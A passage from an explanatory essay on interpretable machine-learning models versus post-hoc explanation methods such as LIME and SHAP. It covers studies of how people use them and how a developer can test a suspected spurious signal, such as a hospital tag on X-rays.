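In a 2019 paper, Rudin argued that people should use models they can read directly for high-stakes decisions, rather than post-hoc explanations, because the explanations may misrepresent the model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept part of this premise, noting that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

Readable models aren't always less accurate than complex ones, though that is the usual objection to them. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM predicted correctly for 90.7% of people in the test data, and the more complex model that SHAP explained did so for 90.4%. A GAM is also easier to repair. A developer who finds the spike at age 38 can lower that part of the curve, and the change affects predictions only for people recorded as 38. This comes close to correcting a faulty line of code, although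 it doesn't restore the missing ages.

However, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a readable model with five or ten features can't do much with text, and that making a model readable can reduce its accuracy or flexibility in some fields. The argument for readable models is therefore strongest for tables of data, such as loan applications. Nobody has a language model that a person could read in the same way.

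More seriously, people can miss errors even in a model they can see completely. One GAM user in the study by Kaur and colleagues looked at the spike, admitted not knowing the reason for it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. In the survey, GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users when the feature names were rearranged, but they considered the model just as ready for use.

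Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in an experiment summarised by Kaur and colleagues, studied how people use models that predict house prices. People found it easier to work out what a model would predict when it had few features. But having fewer features or seeing the model's workings didn't change how willing they were to follow its predictions. Seeing the workings could even make them more likely to follow a mistaken prediction, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

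Rudin's argument is about whether an explanation is true to the model, so these experiments don't refute it. Because a GAM's curves are the model, a developer never has to wonder whether a strange curve comes from the explanation method, but someone still has to recognise that the curve is strange.

### When an explanation helps with debugging

Explanations are most likely to help a developer who already suspects something specific. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that the signal would make more likely. For the hospital tag, this means collecting hand X-rays that have the tag and explaining the model's score for the age group whose X-rays usually have it. A developer who explains the score for a different group, or uses X-rays without the tag, could miss the fault.

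LIME found the word "Posting" without anyone suspecting it, but the conditions were unusually good. The signal was a separate word, any reader could see that it had nothing to do with religion, and it was common. If a signal appears in 22% of messages, ten messages chosen at random have a 92% chance of including at least one that contains it:

```
chance of seeing the signal = 1 − (1 − share of inputs with it)^(inputs read)

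22% of inputs, 10 read:    1 − 0.78^10  ≈ 0.92
 1% of inputs, 10 read:    1 − 0.99^10  ≈ 0.10
 1% of inputs, 299 read:   1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95
```

If only 1% of X-rays had a tag, a developer would have to read the explanations for 299 randomly chosen X-rays to have a 95% chance of seeing a tag, and would still have to notice it. Choosing inputs to test a suspected fault is much quicker. The suspicion can come from knowing how the data were collected, from a group of similar mistakes, or from a drop in accuracy on data from another source, like the drop from 94.0% to 57.3% on the web pages.

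An attribution that highlights the tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it, because the maps of sound models often highlighted the tag too. The developer can check by running the model again, as Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm which of their models were faulty. The developer pastes the tag onto X-rays that don't have it and counts how many predictions move to the suspected group. The developer can then repeat the test on the same X-rays with a meaningless mark of the same size. If both marks change the predictions equally often, the model is probably reacting to any unfamiliar object, and removing tags from the training data may not fix the problem.

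The same test can check whether retraining fixed the fault. If it did, adding the tag should no longer change many predictions. New heat maps would be less conclusive, since they might still highlight the tag after the model had stopped relying on it.
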